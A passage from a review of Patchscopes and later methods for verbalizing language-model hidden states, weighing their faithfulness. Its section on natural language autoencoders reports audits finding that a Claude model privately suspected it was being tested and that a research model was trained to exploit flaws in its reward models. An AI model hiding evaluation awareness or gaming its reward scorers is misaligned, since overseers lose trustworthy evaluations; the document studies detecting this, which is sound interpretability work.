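2. Run it on "The current CEO of" and patch the saved state over the last token.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether the right name appears within 20 tokens.

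The Patchscopes paper calls this a chain-of-thought Patchscope, after prompting a model to write out its reasoning. It describes an equivalent procedure, patching within a single prompt while blocking attention between the prompt's two halves.

Caciularu and his colleagues generated 1,104 two-step questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. The model answered 19.57% of these correctly with plain generation, 35.71% when "Let's think step by step" was added, and 50% with the Patchscope.

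The comparison strongly favored the Patchscope. A question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, and Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so the Patchscope had 1,600 attempts at each question while the baselines had one. The researchers also knew where each question divided into its two steps, which wouldn't be marked in a user's question. Every method was limited to 20 tokens, which severely limits a model that is supposed to write out its reasoning before it answers.

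The step-by-step baseline's score of 35.71% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 46, while the other two scores do (50% is 23 questions and 19.57% is 9). It would fit 15 out of 42 or 10 out of 28, so that baseline may have run on a different set of questions. There is no explanation in the appendix on this experiment.

That appendix does show that the questions covered a narrow range. In 33 of the 46, the first step goes from a food to its country, as in asking for the largest city in sushi's country of origin. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that when the best models knew both facts, they combined them without writing anything down about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. They also warn that a model may link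 the first and last items directly because they often occur together in its training text. "Sushi" and "Tokyo" could well be such a pair, in which case a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had gone through Japan.

Caciularu and Ghandeharioun accept much of this criticism. They write that they wanted a proof of concept rather than a competitor to chain-of-thought prompting, and acknowledge that they exploited the known structure of the questions. Their blog post calls the method "an illustration rather than a generic correction method". The experiment succeeds as a proof of concept, since at least one patch led the model to the right answer on 14 more questions than plain generation answered correctly. But it doesn't measure how often someone could find that patch without knowing the answer.

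### Where the intermediate answer appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), again including Mor Geva, used Patchscopes in *Hopping Too Late* to investigate why moving a hidden state helps. A typical question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final one Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, the team removed questions that a model could still answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

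The researchers patched the hidden state of "Imagine" into a prompt much like the one for describing names, and looked for John Lennon in the output. Across six models, they found the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer at layer 16.9, at the last token of the question. Vocabulary projection, an older method, mostly missed the intermediate answer in early layers.

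Biran and colleagues concluded that models take the two steps in sequence and can fail when the first finishes too late, because the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate answer appeared later on average in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and the smaller Pythia.

They tested the idea more directly with *back-patching*, which takes a state from a later layer and puts it back at an earlier layer of the same token, so the model has more layers left to process it. For 32% to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, back-patching between some pair of layers produced the right answer. As in the Patchscopes experiment, the best pair was chosen in hindsight. They say the method isn't practical, and that chain-of-thought prompting would be far more effective if better answers were the only goal.

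This sequence may hold only for two-step questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied the same kind of Patchscope to questions of up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They saw the expected order with two steps, but with four steps in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at the question's last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject (layer 5.6). They propose that a model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. They also caution that Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and can match the name they are looking for by chance, but the four-step result held when they repeated the analysis with filters for this.

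### Choosing where to patch automatically

Patching is useful as a repair only if the location can be chosen without hindsight. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Llama 2 7B to choose it, without anyone having to divide the question into steps. After the model processes a question once, the classifier predicts from each token's state at layer 15 whether to copy that state back to layer 8 of the same token in a second run.

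On 1,024 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the automatic method raised the share of correct answers from 18.45% to 23.63%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised it to 27.44%, so the automatic method achieved a little over half of that gain.

However, the classifier patched almost every position, typically skipping only one or two, such as the start-of-sentence token or a full stop. The improvement may therefore come mostly from running the question through layers 9 to 15 a second time. Jan and colleagues also drew the classifier's training examples from the same 1,024 questions, which could inflate the score. They chose the layers manually, guided by smaller experiments.

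*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from the model's written reasoning. The model reasons step by step, and the researchers save the hidden state of every token it generates. They then prompt it for the answer alone, replacing the hidden state of the prompt's last token with one saved state at a time to see which ones lead to the right answer. This requires no knowledge of the question's structure, but it saves no computation because the model has to write out its reasoning first. Even reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can contain a state that produces the correct one.

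## Whether the descriptions report the hidden state or the describing model's knowledge

The fact experiments did not show whether an answer such as "New York City" came from the patched state or from the describing model's knowledge, because GPT-J could already produce every fact in the test.

### A control that sees only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, took six of the fact tasks, such as naming a country's currency, and added a control. They gave a model the source text and the question, with no hidden state. They also tested LatentQA, a method that fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states. The models were Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters, and each model interpreted its own states. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over the six tasks:

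| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last even though, as in the original paper, a right answer from any target layer counted.

The control shows that these tasks don't require access to hidden states, so a high score on them is no evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the text. Patchscopes still has to get at least the subject from the hidden state, because it isn't given the source text. Its lower score doesn't show that its descriptions are unfaithful, since it is given only one token's state while the control is given the whole text.

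Li and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct the source text from a single layer 15 state, then had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This scored up to 0.49 on one task, while patching the same state into the verbalizer's first layer never scored above 0.16. An imperfect copy of the text plus general knowledge did better than the Patchscope, which suggests that the state needs to contribute little.

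### Invented people

To separate the two sources of knowledge, the team built PersonaQA, a dataset of made-up people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the inspected model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them, so that only the inspected model was trained on the facts. They then took hidden states from prompts that contained a person's name but none of the facts.

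In the first version of the dataset, the facts fit common associations with the names, so a verbalizer can guess some of the facts. The second version shuffles the facts among the people, and the third uses invented names and answers. Patchscopes and LatentQA both scored zero on all six questions in the third version.

That zero is weaker evidence against Patchscopes than it seems. A model can know a fact without encoding it in the hidden state of a name, because it may retrieve the fact only when a question calls for it. An untrained verbalizer would also have to spell out a word it had never seen. The shuffled version avoids the second problem because its answers are ordinary words, and Patchscopes still scored between 0 and 0.27. Its only scores above 0.10 were for sports and board games, which Li and colleagues attribute to luck, since there are few plausible answers and the method is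 tried at every target layer. The answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so the verbalizer was apparently following its own associations with the names.

The team then reversed the setup and taught the invented facts to the verbalizer. For these tests they enlarged the dataset to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers to each question. The ranges cover the six questions:

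| Which model knew the invented facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected model only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the paper. The inspected model had never been trained on these people, so its states could not have encoded their favourite foods, yet the verbalizer produced them. On average, both methods scored slightly higher than when the inspected model had been trained on the facts.

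Chance probably inflates the Patchscopes figures here too, because Llama 3 has 32 layers to try and there are only ten possible answers. It matters less for LatentQA, which gives one answer at a time and averaged 0.27, compared with 0.10 for random guessing among ten options. Most likely, the verbalizer identified the name from the hidden state and supplied the rest from its own knowledge.

A probe trained on states from a model that had learned the facts averaged about 0.25, which suggests the states contained some of the information, but not much. This makes PersonaQA a hard test for any method.

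Using a verbalizer from another model family could in principle help, since it would have different knowledge. The original paper patched only between models of the same family. Li and colleagues patched Llama 3 states into Ministral, and Patchscopes, using a learned affine map, scored between 0 and 0.14. But it scored only 0.04 to 0.22 when Llama 3 described its own states with the same single pair of layers, so most of the weakness comes from using one pair of layers. The change of family clearly did hurt LatentQA, whose scores fell from between 0.41 and 0.84 to between 0 and 0.20.

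The paper lists its reliance on question answering and 8-billion-parameter models as limitations, although it reports the same trends on some other tasks. It still describes verbalization as promising, provided that experiments control for where the knowledge comes from.

### Purple broccoli

PersonaQA concerns facts that a model learned in training. A hidden state can also carry information from the source prompt, and the verbalizer's learned associations can override that too. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, use a source prompt that describes broccoli as purple. When they patch the state of "broccoli" into "The color of x is green or purple?", the model answers "green".

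To measure how often this happens, they looked up which colours appear most often with various objects in a large text collection. The source prompt always gave the object its second most common colour, and the target prompt offered the two most common ones, in both orders. They divided the objects into a biased group, for which the model clearly prefers the usual colour without context, and an unbiased group, for which it has no such preference. They measured faithfulness as the share of answers that gave the source prompt's colour.

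Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, faithfulness was 18.84% lower on average for the biased group, with drops from 11.84% to 28.47%. Because both groups used the same prompts, a general difficulty in reading colours from states can't explain the gap. However, if the inspected model encodes "purple" more weakly for broccoli than for an object that comes in many colours, part of the gap could come from that weaker signal rather than from the describing model ignoring a strong one.

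Their correction, BALOR, runs the target prompt a second time with the actual word in place of the patched state: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The scores from this run, l(T\*), show what the model expects without the context. BALOR subtracts a multiple of them from the patched run's scores, l(T):

p = softmax((1 + α) l(T) − α l(T\*))

The parameter α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the patched run gives "green" a score of 3 and "purple" a score of 2, while the unpatched run gives them 4 and 1. Patching has moved the scores toward "purple", but not far enough to change the answer. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for "green" and 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple". If patching had not changed the scores, the correction would have no effect.

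On the colour questions, BALOR raised Llama 3 8B's share of faithful answers from 23.40% to 56.42%. The abstract appears to describe this as a relative gain of "up to 33%", but the gain is 33 percentage points, which more than doubles the share. Over 40% of the answers were still wrong.

The evaluation of BALOR also used only the biased group, in which the right answer always differs from the model's default. Any method that pushes answers away from that default would do well on such a test. For example, a patched state that represented broccoli only vaguely would weaken the preference for "green", and BALOR would amplify that into "purple" even if the state contained no information about colour. Testing source prompts that describe green broccoli, or mention no colour, would show how much of the gain comes from reading the state.

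### Training the verbalizer

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) describes a method that is similar to Patchscopes and also needs no training. The method inserts a model's hidden states into a prompt that asks for an interpretation, and the paper proposes using the results to control the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues treat SelfIE as concurrent work. Both methods give an ordinary language model a kind of input that was absent from its training, and the main successors try to fix this by training the verbalizer.

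LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, keeps the patching operation but trains the verbalizer. Each training example combines hidden states, a question and an answer. The researchers run the inspected model on an instruction such as "please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" and save its hidden states, then train the verbalizer to answer a question about how the assistant will respond. The method usually patches in the states of all the tokens at one layer, which helps explain its higher scores in the text-only comparison. Li and colleagues could reconstruct the source text with high fidelity from that many states.

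Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the verbalizer predicts the tokens before or after the ones whose states it receives. They also changed the patch. An oracle adds the new state v to the placeholder's state h instead of replacing it, after scaling v to the same length:

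h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Karvonen's team treat Patchscopes as the untrained version of an oracle and use it as a baseline. On their reconstruction of the shuffled PersonaQA, accuracy for open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the broader training made no clear difference for that model.

This is a partial reply to Li and colleagues. The facts were absent from the source text, and the oracle had never trained on them or on states from the fine-tuned model, so neither the text nor the oracle could have supplied the answers directly. But 14% is a small part of what the inspected models knew, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses at common sports or foods. Karvonen and colleagues didn't use the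 version with fully invented answers, on which LatentQA had scored zero.

The comparison probably understates what Patchscopes can do with careful setup. The untrained models also performed near chance on simple classification, which the authors attribute to the prompt format. In another test, an AI agent had to work out what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Oracles only matched an earlier method that combines Patchscopes with steering, with both scoring 2 out of 5, although that method, unlike the oracles, needed tuning for each task.

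Later tests of the released oracles were less favourable. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, chose three tasks that an oracle can't solve by reconstructing nearby text, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three. One task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, and the oracles output the same few numbers whatever the problem. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge, much as in PersonaQA.

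The team recommends that every evaluation include a run without hidden states. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, the number of layers and the formula for inserting states, but they report only marginal gains in capability.

### Reconstructing the state from its description

An oracle's training needs questions with known answers, and for most of what a model computes nobody knows the answers. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoid this by checking a description against the state itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, whose authors include Adam Pearce of the Patchscopes team, train two copies of the inspected model. The verbalizer V turns a hidden state h into a description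 z, and the reconstructor R tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The *fraction of variance explained* is one minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average state. It is 0 if the descriptions don't help and 1 if reconstruction is perfect. The models first learn from summaries of the source texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the fraction to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions from which the state can be reconstructed well. A penalty for drifting too far from the first stage helps keep the text readable.

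Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, and often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The evidence in this case is good because these examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

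The team also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description suggested this. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The rate fell when they made prompts more realistic or steered Claude away from the idea of a test. That supports using the method to compare conditions, but the team doesn't treat the rates as measures of how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

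A third result has the same problem as PersonaQA. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, partly by training it on documents about a fictional Oxford study. With natural language autoencoders, auditing agents could discover this without access to the training data, and some descriptions mentioned the study by name. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it already contained information about the study.

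Where the information came from hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find out what a model has learned, but it matters for the claim that a particular state contained that information. Autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't produce these terms, which is some evidence that the states contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that a verbalizer could infer things the state doesn't encode.

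### Why good reconstruction doesn't make every sentence true

The descriptions contain many false details. One of the Opus 4.6 descriptions included the false claim that a passage about Korean history cited a particular royal chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated across several tokens are more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

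In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Even so, a different language model, given only the description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A claim without support in the text could still be true of the hidden state, for example if it concerns what the model predicts will come next, so the 76% to 93% range doesn't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the state. But it is hard to defend invented names and quotations that way.

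The training objective can reward a false description if it helps the reconstructor. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle points the reconstructor toward Korean history even if the passage doesn't cite the chronicle. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the same problem, in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim whose content is false.

A true statement can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely states that point up, down, left and right. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two point in opposite directions and average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected error as before. In their training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly flat rate of false claims.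 They propose a different reward, based on removing noise from a state using its description, which limited the increase in unsupported claims and defects.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from describing it truly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one of a different state in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy with one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

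### Reception

By 2026, researchers treated Patchscopes as an established, training-free method and as one source of evidence among several. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) present it and the Jacobian lens as complements to trained lenses, and caution that lenses alone don't establish causes. Barez and colleagues call shortcuts such as reconstructing the source text "severe and prevalent" in existing verbalizers, and conclude that strong scores alone don't show that a description is faithful.

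Web searches found no published reply from the Patchscopes authors to Li and colleagues or to Gong and colleagues, though Li's team thanks Ghandeharioun for helpful conversations.
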